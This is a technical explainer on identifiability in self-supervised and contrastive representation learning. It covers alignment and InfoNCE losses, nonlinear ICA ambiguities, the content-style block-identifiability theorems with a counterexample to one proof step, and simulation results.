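# Identifiability from alignment objectives in self-supervised and contrastive learning: what assuming a global optimum proves and what it leaves out

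## What is an alignment loss, and when is a representation called identifiable?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, turns an observation such as a photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation, which engineers then reuse for other tasks, such as classifying images or estimating depth. In one large family of methods, engineers create a pair of images by altering the same photograph in two different ways, then train the encoder to give both images similar representations.

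Since about 2020, a series of theorems has connected this practice to the older statistical question of whether hidden causes can be recovered from their mixed effects alone. The theorems concern an encoder that achieves the lowest possible training loss on unlimited data. Under assumptions about how the data arose, such an encoder must recover the hidden factors behind the data, or a definite part of them, up to an ambiguity stated in each theorem. This kind of guarantee is called identifiability.

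### Positive pairs and collapse

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a standard example of the training method. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, SimCLR cuts out a random patch, stretches it back to full size, then randomly distorts the colours and blurs the result. Two runs might give a bluish close-up of the dog's head and a pale view of the whole animal. Those two views form a positive pair, while a view of the dog and a view of another photograph form a negative pair.

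Write g for the encoder and (x, x′) for a positive pair. The alignment loss is

Align(g) = E ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

where E stands for the average over all positive pairs and ‖·‖ for ordinary distance. (Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, also allow other powers of the distance.) The loss is zero when both views of every item land on the same point.

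A constant encoder also minimises the alignment loss. Let g(x) = c for every x, where c is a fixed vector. Then ‖c − c‖² = 0 for every pair, so the loss reaches its global minimum even though the encoder's output carries no information about the input. This outcome is called collapse, and it happens in practice. When Wang and Isola trained encoders with a heavy weight on alignment and a light weight on the term that opposes it, every image ended up at the same vector.

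Any workable method therefore needs more than alignment. It can allow only invertible encoders, which cannot discard information, or it can add a loss term that favours spread-out representations, as SimCLR does with negative pairs.

### InfoNCE

The usual loss with negative pairs is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It turns training into a recognition task. The encoder receives a view x and K candidates x₁, …, x_K. One candidate is the true partner x′, and the other K − 1 are views of items drawn at random. The loss is

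InfoNCE(g) = −E log [ exp(s(x, x′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s(x, y) measures the similarity between g(x) and g(y). In SimCLR it is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum is over all K candidates, including the true partner, and E now averages over the sampled negatives as well as the pair. The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner.

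A constant encoder makes all similarities equal, so the fraction is 1/K and the loss is log K, or 1.39 with four candidates. If the true partner instead has similarity 1, the three others have similarity 0, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is e²/(e² + 3), about 0.71, and the loss drops to 0.34, so collapse no longer minimises the loss. Real training uses far more candidates, with up to 16,382 negatives for each positive pair in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

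Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, at the optimum, exp(s(x, x′)/τ) is proportional to p(x′ | x)/p(x′), which is how many times likelier x′ is as the partner of x than as a random draw. This holds for any number of negatives. An encoder that reaches the optimum has therefore fitted the exact statistics of how pairs arise, and theorems about hidden factors rely on this.

The logarithm splits the loss into two pieces,

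−s(x, x′)/τ + log Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ)

and the first piece is alignment in disguise. SimCLR scales its outputs to length 1, and for two vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so a larger cosine means a smaller squared distance. Wang and Isola proved what happens to the whole as the number of negatives grows. After subtraction of log K, which would otherwise grow without bound, the loss tends to

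−(1/τ) E[g(x)·g(x′)] + E log E′ exp(g(x)·g(x⁻)/τ)

where x⁻ is an independent random view and E′ averages over it. The first term is smallest exactly when the encoder is perfectly aligned. The second is smallest when the representations spread evenly over the unit sphere, provided some encoder can achieve that, and Wang and Isola called this property uniformity. Until then the common account of contrastive training was that it maximises the mutual information between views, an account that sat badly with experiments in which tighter bounds on that information gave worse representations. Wang and Isola tested their alternative by training on the two properties directly. On STL-10, a small image benchmark, their best encoder of this kind reached 81.15% accuracy against 80.46% for the best one trained with the contrastive loss alone. Later proofs often put an entropy term in place of uniformity,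 and the two are close relatives, though not the same thing for a finite number of negatives.

### Hidden factors and grades of recovery

Alignment and uniformity are properties of the representation alone. Whether a representation is *correct* is another matter, and the question has no meaning until someone states what it ought to match. The theorems do this with a latent-variable model,

x = f(z)

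in which z is a list of latent factors and f, the mixing function, turns them into an observation. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest thinking of f as a graphics program: it takes an object type, a colour, a position and the lighting, and returns an image. The usual assumption is that f is smooth and invertible, so that two different settings of the factors never give the same image. Alterations enter at the level of the factors too. In the version of von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, the partner view is x′ = f(z′), where z′ is a random modification of z; the factors that never change between views are the content and the rest are the style.

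The composite h(z) = g(f(z)) maps the true factors z to the learned representation, and every theorem in this field is about what h can be. Perfect recovery would mean h(z) = z, but the data can't determine whether an object's position should come first or second in the list, or whether its units are centimetres or inches. We therefore decide in advance which differences between h(z) and z to allow.

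*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) defines identifiability relative to a class of admissible mixing functions, a class of admissible distributions for the factors, and a group S of allowed transformations. The model is identifiable up to S if, whenever two admissible models with mixing functions f and f* produce the same distribution of observations, S contains f*⁻¹∘f, which maps the factors of the first model to those of the second. The parallel requirement for a training loss is that h belongs to S for every global minimiser g, and in both cases a smaller S gives a stronger guarantee.

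The strongest form of identifiability in common use allows h only to reorder and rescale the factors, so each factor has its own coordinate, in unknown order and units. Linear identifiability allows h(z) = Az for any invertible matrix A. Each coordinate may then mix several factors, but any weighted sum of the true factors is also a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. The weakest form allows h to be any invertible function, which preserves the information in the factors but nothing about how they are arranged.

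That weakest grade is trivial when applied to all of z, because f is invertible and so even the identity encoder, g(x) = x, meets it. It is informative only when applied to part of z, as when the representation contains everything about the content and nothing about the style. This is called block-identifiability. Another grade allows a permutation plus a separate invertible function on each coordinate. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) takes it as the natural target when mixing is nonlinear, because independent factors remain independent under any such coordinate-wise change. This grade is neither stronger nor weaker than linear identifiability, since it allows nonlinear changes to each factor but no mixing between factors, while linear identifiability allows mixing but no nonlinear changes.

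### Why single observations are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the field where these questions first arose. In its standard example, several people talk in a room with several microphones, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the mixed recordings. If the mixing is linear and the sources are statistically independent, they can be recovered up to permutation and rescaling, as long as at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Two or more Gaussian sources cannot be separated from each other because the density of a standard Gaussian in several dimensions depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation mixes the sources without changing their joint distribution. *DSReg* (2026) concludes that, for Gaussian latent factors, no criterion that depends only on the distribution of a representation can detect such a rotation.

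Excluding Gaussian sources is not enough for identifiability when the mixing function is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted.

A construction that goes back to work by Georges Darmois in the early 1950s shows that independent components need not be the true sources. Take any two-dimensional data (x₁, x₂) with a density. Let y₁ be the fraction of the data whose first coordinate falls below x₁. Let y₂ be the fraction, among data that share the value x₁, whose second coordinate falls below x₂. Then y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of y₁, so the two are independent. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka,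 2023) points out that if independence were enough to identify the true sources, the first recorded coordinate would always be a true source, up to a change of scale. If two microphones recorded a mixture of two voices, the first would always have picked up a single voice. Starting the construction from x₂ would imply the same about the second microphone.

For a second construction, let z = (z₁, z₂) be standard Gaussian, and rotate each point about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance r from the origin. The point (1, 0) has r = 1, so it turns 90 degrees and goes to (0, 1). The point (2, 0) turns 180 degrees and goes to (−2, 0). Points farther out turn farther, so the horizontal axis winds into a spiral.

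In polar coordinates, the map m sends (r, θ) to (r, θ + πr/2), so it rotates each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on the radius. The Gaussian is uniform on each circle, so these rotations leave it unchanged, and the new coordinates are again two independent standard Gaussians. But m is not linear. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 0) to (−2, 0), while a linear map that sent (1, 0) to (0, 1) would send (2, 0) to (0, 2). The factors m(z) with mixing function f∘m⁻¹ produce exactly the same observations as the factors z with mixing function f, so no amount of data can determine which pair is correct.

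This argument doesn't require the factors to be Gaussian. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) transforms each factor separately to make its distribution Gaussian, then rotates the result. Gresele and colleagues add a final step that reverses the per-factor transformations, which restores the original distribution. Buchholz and colleagues describe a version for uniformly distributed factors in which the rotation fades to zero before the edge of a small ball, so a false solution can match the true one everywhere outside the ball. An analyst therefore needs something besides independence, either a restriction on f, which most of Buchholz and colleagues' paper pursues, or richer data.

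### What a second view adds

The impossibility proofs assume that each observation is independent of all others. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains why relaxing this assumption helps for time series. Independent factors that persist over time must be independent of each other at every time lag as well as at the same moment, and each lag adds a condition that a false solution must satisfy. Positive pairs work in a similar way, because a false solution must also reproduce the joint distribution of (x, x′).

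In the spiral example, suppose the alteration keeps z₁ fixed and draws z₂ afresh, giving the pair z = (1, 0) and z′ = (1, √3). Their distances from the origin are 1 and 2, so the spiral map turns the first by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), and the second by 180 degrees, to (−1, −√3). The first coordinates are now 0 and −1. An encoder that outputs the true z₁ has zero alignment loss on this pair, while one that outputs the first spiralled coordinate has a loss of 1. Pairs can therefore reveal the spiral, which single observations could not. They don't determine the scale of z₁, because z₁³ agrees across the two views just as well.

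How the pairs arise determines which ambiguities remain, and therefore which grade of recovery is possible. Let z′ instead be z plus a random step that has no preferred direction and the same typical length everywhere. The spiral sends (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are 1 apart, to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart. An analyst who assumes equal steps everywhere can use such distortions to reject the spiral. But a constant rotation leaves all distances and the distribution of steps unchanged, so for Gaussian factors it is as undetectable in pairs as it was in single observations.

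### Population loss and training loss

The letter E in the formulas denotes an expectation, an average over the true distribution of the data. A loss defined with this average is a population loss, an idealisation that nobody can compute. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives both the population form of InfoNCE and its empirical counterpart, which replaces the expectation with an average over m sampled pairs, each with its own negatives.

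The training loss and the expected loss over the data distribution can have quite different minimisers. A flexible enough encoder could send all views of each training photograph to a single point, with the points for different photographs well spaced over the sphere in any arrangement. It would have a very low training loss but need not have learned anything about new photographs. Wang and Isola also observe that when all the views come from a finite collection of items, no encoder is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, because perfect alignment leaves only finitely many distinct points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly. So no encoder can reach the ideal optimum, where both terms are at their separate minima, on an actual training set.

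A global minimiser is an encoder that attains the lowest possible loss. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss on a sample of the data, and stops when the training budget runs out. Chen and colleagues ran their default setting for 100 passes through the data and noted that performance had not yet peaked. Even when the loss levels off, nothing guarantees that it has reached its lowest possible value. Reizinger and colleagues, who favour the identifiability programme, list the assumptions of infinite data and convergence to the global optimum among the gaps between theory and practice.

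### How researchers score recovery

Testing whether an encoder has recovered the true factors requires knowing them, so the tests mostly use simulated data or rendered images. The most common score is R². The researcher fits a regression that predicts a true factor from the representation, then computes 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the factor's variance. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the factor's average. The type of regression has to match the kind of identifiability claimed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that content is recovered only up to an invertible function, so they mainly use kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. A claim of linear identifiability should be tested with linear regression.

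For recovery factor by factor the standard score is the mean correlation coefficient. One computes the correlation of every true factor with every learned coordinate, pairs factors with coordinates so as to make the total as large as possible, ignoring signs, and averages over the pairs. For two independent standard Gaussian factors one can work out all three scores exactly:

| What the encoder returns | Mean correlation coefficient | R², linear regression | R², ideal nonlinear regression |
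|---|---|---|---|
| The factors, swapped and rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The factors, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The factors, rotated by 90 degrees times the radius | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

A reported R² near 1 is hard to interpret without knowing which regression produced it. Dependence between factors can also make R² misleading. If an encoder keeps one factor and discards a second that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, linear regression still predicts the discarded factor with an R² of 0.81.

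Most published figures for self-supervised models are linear-probe accuracies, not recovery scores. To get one, the researcher freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its output with human labels, and reports the classifier's accuracy on test images. SimCLR's 76.5% on the ImageNet photograph collection is an example. Chen and colleagues call such accuracy "a proxy for representation quality", but it can overstate or understate recovery.

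A linear probe's score can overstate how much information a representation retains, because a class label is only one fact about an image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on rendered objects with small crops and colour distortion. A linear classifier then predicted the object's class with an accuracy of 1.00, while the R² for the hue of the spotlight was 0.00. Losing the hue would be expected because the training pairs varied in colour, but the class accuracy gave no sign of the loss. A linear probe's score can also understate what is retained. In speech recordings, van den Oord and colleagues' linear probe identified the phone, a basic unit of speech sound, 64.6% of the time, while a classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5% from the same representation, which therefore held information that no linear classifier could fully use. Hyvärinen and colleagues object more generally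 that a probe's result depends on the task, since the best representation for one classification problem may not be the best for another.

Success at the training task does not guarantee a good representation. When Chen and colleagues trained models with only one type of alteration at a time, the models could pick out the true partner almost perfectly, but their representations still did poorly on the linear probe. For cropping, they suspected a shortcut. Patches of the same photograph tend to share its colours, so a network can match them by colour histogram alone.

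## What did von Kügelgen and co-authors prove about content and style?

An encoder with a low alignment loss has learned to ignore whatever the alterations change, but it may not have kept everything they leave alone, as collapse shows. In 2021 von Kügelgen and colleagues published three theorems about when an encoder does both. Most earlier identifiability results for pairs of views assumed that the latent factors are independent and that any of them may change from one view to the next. Neither assumption suits methods like SimCLR, because the features of real scenes depend on each other and engineers choose crops and colour changes to keep some features the same.

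### The content-style model

An observation is x = f(z) with z = (c, s), where c holds n_c content variables and s holds n_s style variables, all continuous. The latent space Z = C × S must be open and simply connected, meaning that every closed loop in Z can shrink to a point without leaving Z. Under the joint density p_z, the variables may depend on each other in any way, and style may depend on content.

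The partner view comes about in three steps. The content stays as it is, so c′ = c. Chance picks a subset A of the style variables, with probability p_A(A). The variables in A then take new values from a density p(s′_A | s_A), while the other style variables keep their old ones. In symbols,

p(z′ | z, A) = δ(c′ − c) · δ(s′_B − s_B) · p(s′_A | s_A)

where B stands for the style variables outside A, and δ puts all the probability on exact equality. The random subset is there because an alteration rarely touches every style variable at once: a colour distortion doesn't move the object, and a mirror flip doesn't change the colours.

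In this model, the choice of alterations determines what counts as content, regardless of its meaning or importance. An engineer who adds colour distortion to the alterations turns colour into style, even if a later task depends on it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about this for medical images in particular.

The theorems compare an original with one altered view, whereas SimCLR alters both views, but this makes little difference. If one alteration changes the style variables in A and the other changes those in A′, the two views differ in every variable in A or A′, and the same conditions apply.

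### Augmentation as a counterfactual

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also give the model a causal reading. Suppose that nature produces a scene by the equations

c := f_c(u_c), s := f_s(c, u_s)

where u_c and u_s are independent random inputs. Content may influence style but not the reverse. For example, the species of an animal (content) affects the background (style), because polar bears mostly live on snow.

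Suppose we want to know how a photograph of a polar bear would have looked if the style had been randomly different and everything else the same. We keep u_c and u_s at the values that produced the photograph, replace the equation for s with s := f̃_s(c, u_s, u_A), where u_A is fresh randomness, and render the result. Causal researchers call this a soft intervention because the new value of s may still depend on its old causes, whereas a hard intervention removes that dependence. The content stays the same because s does not appear in the equation for c. If style influenced content, changing the style would also change the content, and the assumption c′ = c would be hard to justify.

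This reading motivates the model, but the proofs use only the distribution of pairs, so they hold regardless of which causal structure produced the dependence between c and s.

### Block-identifiability and the three theorems

Let ĉ be the first n_c coordinates of g(x), the part of the representation meant for content. The encoder block-identifies the content if ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. No style enters ĉ because h takes only c as its input, and no content is lost because h is invertible.

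All three theorems, numbered 4.2 to 4.4, share these conditions (the last two also cite a fourth, which the paper never lists):

1. The mixing function f: Z → X is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
2. The density p_z is smooth, and p_z(z) > 0 almost everywhere on Z. Every combination of content and style can therefore occur, though some may be rare.
3. For every style variable s_l there is a subset A that contains it and has p_A(A) > 0. For this A, p(s′_A | s_A) is smooth in both arguments and positive for all s′_A in some open set around s_A.

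The third condition requires every style variable to be able to change by small amounts, though not necessarily on its own. Without this condition, something the analyst regards as style could stay the same in both views and so behave as content. For example, if an alteration always shifted a style variable s by exactly 1, sin(2πs) would be the same in both views, and a perfectly aligned encoder could include it. Similarly, if two style variables s₁ and s₂ always shifted by the same random amount, their difference s₁ − s₂ would never change.

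Theorem 4.2 is about generative models. Suppose a model has the structure described above with the correct number of style variables, its own densities and mixing function f̂ satisfy the three conditions, and it reproduces the true density p(x, x′) for every pair. Then the encoder f̂⁻¹ block-identifies the content. In practice, however, generative models of this type do not scale well to large images.

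Theorem 4.3 drops the generative model. Let g: X → Z be any smooth, invertible encoder that minimises

E ‖g(x)₁:n_c − g(x′)₁:n_c‖²

where the subscript means that only the first n_c coordinates count. Then g block-identifies the content. The remaining n_s coordinates are free and give the encoder somewhere to put the style, which it can't discard because it is invertible. Some architectures, known as normalising flows, are invertible by design, but the encoders in SimCLR and its relatives are not.

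Theorem 4.4 is the one closest to practice. The encoder g: X → (0,1)^n_c may be any smooth function whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. It minimises

L(g) = E ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where H is the differential entropy, H = −∫ q(y) log q(y) dy, and q is the density of the encoder's outputs. The entropy is 0 when the outputs spread evenly over the unit cube, negative when they do not, and tends to −∞ as they gather at a point. According to the theorem, every minimiser block-identifies the content. Most of the proof is sound, but its last step fails when there are two or more content variables.

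### One content variable and one style variable

Let c be the size of an object, with density 2c between 0 and 1, so that large objects are more common. Let s be the brightness of the scene, independent of size and uniform between 0 and 1. The alteration keeps c and draws a new s from the same uniform distribution. One can then work out the loss of a few encoders exactly, writing each as a function of the hidden factors:

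| Encoder's output | Alignment term | Entropy | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| c² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − c² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| s | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (c² + s)/2 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| a constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

The true size c does not minimise the objective, because its values are concentrated towards 1, whereas the values of c² are spread evenly. Brightness is also spread evenly, but it fails because it differs between the views. Only c² and 1 − c² bring the objective to zero, and either one determines the object's size exactly.

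### The proof of Theorem 4.4

The first step is to find the lowest possible loss. The alignment term is never negative and the entropy on the unit cube is never positive, so L(g) ≥ 0 for every encoder. To show that some encoder reaches 0, von Kügelgen and colleagues use the Darmois construction. In the theory of nonlinear ICA that construction produces false solutions. Here it provides a correct one. Define

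d_i(c) = P(C_i ≤ c_i | C₁ = c₁, …, C_{i−1} = c_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, n_c

so that d_i is the rank of the i-th content variable, as a fraction, among all items that agree on the earlier ones. The vector d(c) is uniform on the unit cube, whatever the dependence among the content variables. In the example there is only one variable and d(c) = c².

Let g* be the encoder that inverts the mixing function, keeps the content and applies d. Its output d(c) is the same for both views, so the alignment term is 0, and is uniformly distributed, so the entropy is 0. Neither the alignment term nor −H can be negative, so the minimum loss is 0 and every minimiser must make both terms 0. Every minimiser therefore gives identical outputs for the two views with probability 1, and its outputs are uniformly distributed, because the uniform distribution is the only one on the cube with an entropy of 0.

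The second step shows that a minimiser can't depend on style. Let h = g∘f, so that the encoder's output is h(c, s), and suppose that h depends on some style variable s_l. Then some coordinate of h has a nonzero derivative with respect to s_l at some point (c*, s*). The derivative is continuous, so that coordinate strictly rises or strictly falls as s_l increases over a short interval around s*_l. Two views that share the content c*, one with s_l slightly above s*_l and the other slightly below, therefore have different outputs.

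A single such pair could have probability zero, so the proof needs a region of them. By continuity, the outputs also differ for all pairs close enough to this one, which form an open set. Conditions 2 and 3 give that set positive probability, because all combinations of factors occur and s_l can move by small amounts in either direction. (When A leaves some style variables unchanged, the possible pairs fill only a lower-dimensional slice of the space of all (c, s, s′), but the open set still meets this slice in a region of positive probability.) So the outputs differ with positive probability, which contradicts the first step.

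In the example, an encoder could return c² for every object except those with a size between 0.50 and 0.51, where it also adds a small term that varies smoothly with brightness. Only 1% of objects fall in this range, but their two views nearly always get different outputs, so the alignment term is above zero and the encoder is not a minimiser.

Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 share their second step but reach it differently. In Theorem 4.2, the generative model has identical content in both views by construction. Because the model matches the true distribution of pairs, the same must hold for real pairs. In Theorem 4.3, which uses an invertible encoder, the true inverse f⁻¹ gives an alignment loss of 0, so every other minimiser must also reach 0.

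The remaining step is to show that h, now a function of c alone, is invertible. With one content variable, this follows from uniformity. If h rose and then fell, it would have a turning point, near which it would map a wide range of inputs to a narrow range of outputs. The density of the outputs would go to infinity there, but a uniform density equals 1 everywhere. A smooth h must therefore always rise or always fall, so c² and 1 − c² are the only minimisers in the example.

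The theorem's smoothness assumption matters because it excludes functions that preserve a uniform distribution but merge different content values. Suppose u is a content variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to ½, and then falls back to 0, also has uniform outputs, but it gives the same output for u = 0.2 and u = 0.8. The theorem excludes this function because it has a corner at ½. A ReLU network, a common type that computes functions made of straight pieces, can represent it exactly.

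### Where the last step fails

When there are several content variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues borrow a result from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) about differentiable maps between two simply connected spaces of a certain kind. If the inputs and outputs both have densities that are positive and finite everywhere, such a map is supposed to be a bijection, that is, invertible. The proof first shows that the map neither flattens nor folds the space at any point, so the determinant of its matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) is never zero. It then gives an argument that the map is proper, which means that the inputs mapped into any closed and bounded part of the output space themselves form a closed and bounded set. Together these properties imply invertibility.

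On an open cube the second property can fail. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two content variables (u₁, u₂), uniform on the unit square. A first map sends each point to the unit disc, at distance √u₁ from the centre and angle 2πk·u₂, where k is a whole number of at least 2, so the point circles the centre k times as u₂ runs from 0 to 1. The square root makes the result uniform over the disc. A second map, again a Darmois construction, sends the disc back to the square and makes the distribution uniform there.

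The combined map is smooth, its Jacobian determinant equals k everywhere, and its outputs are uniform on the square. But it sends k different points to the same point. With k = 2, the contents (0.25, 0.20) and (0.25, 0.70) both map to about (0.25, 0.66).

Cai and colleagues work with pairs of images and captions, but the example applies here unchanged. An encoder that computes this map of the content and ignores the style produces uniform outputs that agree across views, so its loss is 0. It is therefore a global minimiser under all the conditions of Theorem 4.4, but it is not invertible.

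The lost information can include everything needed to predict a class label. Suppose the label depends on whether u₂ is above or below ½. For every output of the encoder with k = 2, the two possible contents are equally likely and have opposite labels. No classifier could predict the label from the representation better than chance, even though content alone determines the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that SimCLR classifies images well because object class is a content variable. At the exact minimum of their loss, that explanation also requires the representation to preserve the content that determines class, and this example shows that it may not.

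A weaker theorem still holds. Every smooth minimiser depends only on the content and is locally invertible around almost every value of it, so it can distinguish nearby contents but may confuse distant ones. Cai and colleagues proved this version for their own setting and withdrew the claim of global recovery made in an earlier draft. They also separately assume that the functions in the Darmois construction are smooth, which von Kügelgen and colleagues had derived from the smoothness of p_z. Global recovery holds if h is proper and its Jacobian determinant is never zero, but nobody can check either property from the loss.

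The gap doesn't affect Theorem 4.3, where the encoder is invertible as a whole and maps onto all of Z. For any value ĉ of its content block, the outputs with that value form one connected copy of S. These outputs come from the contents c with h(c) = ĉ, and each such c contributes a separate copy of S. A connected set can't consist of several separate copies, so there is only one such c. The borrowed result also holds on spheres of dimension two or more, because every continuous map from a sphere is proper.

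*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) still uses the faulty step. The paper separates what several types of data share from what is private to each, and it cites the same result to conclude that the map from the shared information to each encoder's output is invertible.

### What an invertible function can do to the content

Block-identifiability leaves almost entirely open how the coordinates of the learned representation encode the content. The Darmois construction already gives different answers for different orders of the content variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* points out more generally that one can transform the data before applying the construction, so almost any function of the data can become the first component of the result. The same freedom exists here, so if an image's content consists of an object's width and height, the first coordinate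 of a minimiser can track width, height, or area.

A linear classifier may fail on such a representation. If the content is again uniform on the unit square and the label marks whether a point is in the left or the right half, a vertical line at ½ separates the classes perfectly. A representation can twist this square by rotating every point within 0.4 of the centre by 180 degrees, with the angle fading smoothly to zero between 0.4 and 0.5. The twist preserves area, so the points are still uniform, and both views of an item still agree. The twisted representation therefore also has a loss of 0. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) uses a similar twist of a uniform square as a counterexample to another identifiability claim.

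The twist is invertible, so the representation still determines the label. But the twist swaps the classes from left to right in the inner disc, which covers half the square, and leaves the corners unchanged. The old line now misclassifies more than half of all points, and no other straight line separates the classes. Theorem 4.4 would allow a representation on which linear probes do badly, so it can't explain why they do well on SimCLR's representations.

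This problem does not arise with a single content variable, because the only minimisers are the rank of the content and its mirror image. A threshold on the content therefore remains a threshold on the representation. With several variables, reducing the ambiguity requires stronger assumptions. For example, *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) aims to identify individual content factors using a model in which the strength of the augmentation determines each factor's variance.

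### From entropy to InfoNCE

Von Kügelgen and colleagues present Theorem 4.4 as a justification of contrastive learning with InfoNCE, arguing that InfoNCE with many negatives approximates alignment plus entropy. Cai and colleagues point out that even with infinitely many negatives, the second term of InfoNCE averages a similarity function of fixed width over pairs of outputs rather than computing the entropy itself, and InfoNCE and the alignment-plus-entropy loss need not have the same minimisers.

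InfoNCE and L can rank encoders differently, as a small example shows. The example has one content variable, outputs between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1, and minus the squared distance as the similarity. An encoder with uniform outputs has a limiting InfoNCE loss of about −0.15, after subtracting log K. A smooth but very steep encoder that sends half the items close to 0 and the other half close to 1 has a lower loss, about −0.38, even though it has nearly collapsed to two points and the entropy term in L would penalise it heavily. Different temperatures and output spaces give different results, so the example doesn't show that InfoNCE fails in practice, but it does show that a proof about L doesn't automatically apply to InfoNCE.

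### The simulation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. The content c was Gaussian. The style was a + Bc plus Gaussian noise, where the matrix B sets how strongly each style variable depends on the content. A random invertible three-layer network turned the ten variables into observations. To make a partner view, they added Gaussian noise to each style variable with a fixed probability.

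The encoder was a seven-layer network with five outputs. It trained for 300,000 steps on InfoNCE with minus the squared distance as the similarity and 6,144 candidates. Afterwards the researchers fitted regressions from the five outputs to the true factors. They repeated each setting with three random seeds. The average R² scores were:

| Chance that a style variable changes | Dependence in the data | Content, kernel regression | Content, linear regression | Style, kernel regression | Style, linear regression |
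|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | the same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The content scores are better than the theorem requires. Its conclusion allows arbitrary curved functions of the content, but linear regression did almost as well as kernel regression, so the encoders had learned a nearly linear function. They also did not fold the content. An ideal regression on the encoder that wraps the square twice around the disc would recover u₁ perfectly but u₂ with an R² of only 0.25. Cai and colleagues also found scores near 1 in simulations with ten shared variables. The counterexample proves that folded minimisers exist, but these experiments suggest that training does not usually reach them, at least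 for simple Gaussian data.

The style R² of 0.80 in the last row is consistent with a representation that contains no style. Style depends on content in that row, so a regression can partly predict style from the content that the encoder kept. The theorem rules out a representation that changes when s changes and c does not, but it allows s and c to be correlated.

In the experiment, the researchers drew the covariance matrices and B from distributions under which content contributes on average 25 units of variance to each style variable, and independent noise contributes 5. An encoder that isolated the content perfectly would therefore score about 25/30, or 0.83, at predicting style, which is close to the observed 0.80.

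The third row needs a different explanation, because content and style are independent there, although the content variables depend on each other and so do the style variables. A representation of pure content would therefore score 0 for style, but the encoders scored 0.37, so they had encoded some style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. When content variables are strongly correlated, fewer numbers are enough to describe them, and in this setting an encoder with only three outputs already recovered nearly all the content. An encoder with five outputs used the remaining capacity to encode style, which increases the entropy.

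That leak doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the trained encoders were not exact minimisers of L. An exact minimiser could fill all five outputs with content and would contain no style, since five correlated Gaussian variables still have a positive density in five dimensions. The last row may include some of the same leakage, since its content variables are correlated too, but an R² score can't separate style that leaked in from style that the content predicts.

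## When does contrastive learning recover every latent factor?

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, some factors stay identical between the two views, and the encoder keeps those and drops the rest. Other theorems assume that every factor changes between the views. If the changes follow a known distribution, an encoder that minimises a contrastive loss recovers all the factors up to a rotation or a similarly mild ambiguity.

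### Time segments and auxiliary variables

The earliest of these results concerns time series. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments and trained a network to identify which segment each data point came from. Suppose the recording mixes several voices, each of which grows louder and quieter over time. In segment t, voice i has the density

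p_t(s_i) ∝ exp(λ_i(t) q(s_i))

where q is a fixed function and λ_i(t) changes between segments. With q(s) = −s²/2, this is a Gaussian with variance 1/λ_i(t). If all segments are equally long, the best possible classifier gives segment t, compared with segment 1, the log-odds

Σᵢ (λ_i(t) − λ_i(1)) q(s_i) + a constant that depends only on t.

The mixing function cancels because it is the same in both segments. The network computes its log-odds as weighted sums of the units in its last hidden layer, so with unlimited data those sums must equal weighted sums of q(s₁), …, q(s_n). If the voices' loudness varies independently enough, solving these equations gives the q(s_i) as an invertible linear function of the hidden layer. Linear ICA can then separate the q(s_i) because they are independent and not Gaussian.

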